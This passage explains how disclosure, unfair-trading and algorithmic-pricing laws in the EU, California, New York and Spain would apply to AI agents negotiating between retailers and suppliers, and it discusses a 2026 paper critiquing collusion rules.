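Since August 2026, the Act has also required developers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. A California law in force since 2019 prohibits using a bot online to deceive someone about its artificial identity in order to encourage a sale or purchase. These laws can help a supplier find out that the retailer's agent is a machine, but they don't help the agent determine whether the supplier is a person, as some accommodating agents would need to do.

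The planned Digital Fairness Act is at an earlier stage. The European Commission's work program scheduled a proposal for the end of 2026, which would need approval from the European Parliament and the member states' governments to become law. The Commission's consultation covered manipulative website designs and personalized prices that exploit consumers' weaknesses. The act could therefore matter if the retailer used an agent to haggle with shoppers, but it would probably not protect a workshop that sells to the retailer, because the workshop is a business.

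New York's 2025 pricing disclosure law requires sellers to tell consumers when an algorithm sets a price using their personal data. Another New York law from that year restricts software that coordinates rents among landlords.

California's law, in force since January 2026, is broader. It prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing others to adopt the prices or terms the algorithm recommends. The law could apply if competing retailers used one developer's agent to hold down what they pay suppliers. A developer that pressured its customers to adopt a common fair-split rule might also need legal advice, even if the rule benefited suppliers.

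Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, criticize the 2025 California and New York laws as attempts to suppress implicit communication between algorithms. They prove that a broad class of learning algorithms can't fully use what they learn without generating information valuable to the players. A complete ban on such information would therefore also ban useful learning. But their proof depends on games built to produce this result. They also support closer scrutiny of shared software suppliers and of data that reveals competitors' secrets. California's law, which targets shared algorithms, is closer to that position than their criticism suggests.

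The EU's 2019 directive on unfair trading practices is the law that reaches furthest into the retailer's bargaining, and it applies whether or not AI is involved. It protects food suppliers from buyers in a higher turnover bracket. Buyers generally have to pay within 30 days for perishable food and 60 days for other food, and can charge for shelf space only if the supplier clearly agreed to it beforehand. Late payment and shelf-space fees are two of the easiest ways to evade a fixed split, and the directive limits both, although a supplier with no other customer may agree to the fee anyway.

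Spain goes further by forbidding food buyers to pay a supplier less than its cost of production. If that cost is 200 and the goods are worth 300 to the retailer, the retailer's agent can't pay 190, but it can still pay 210 and keep 90 of the 100 units of surplus.
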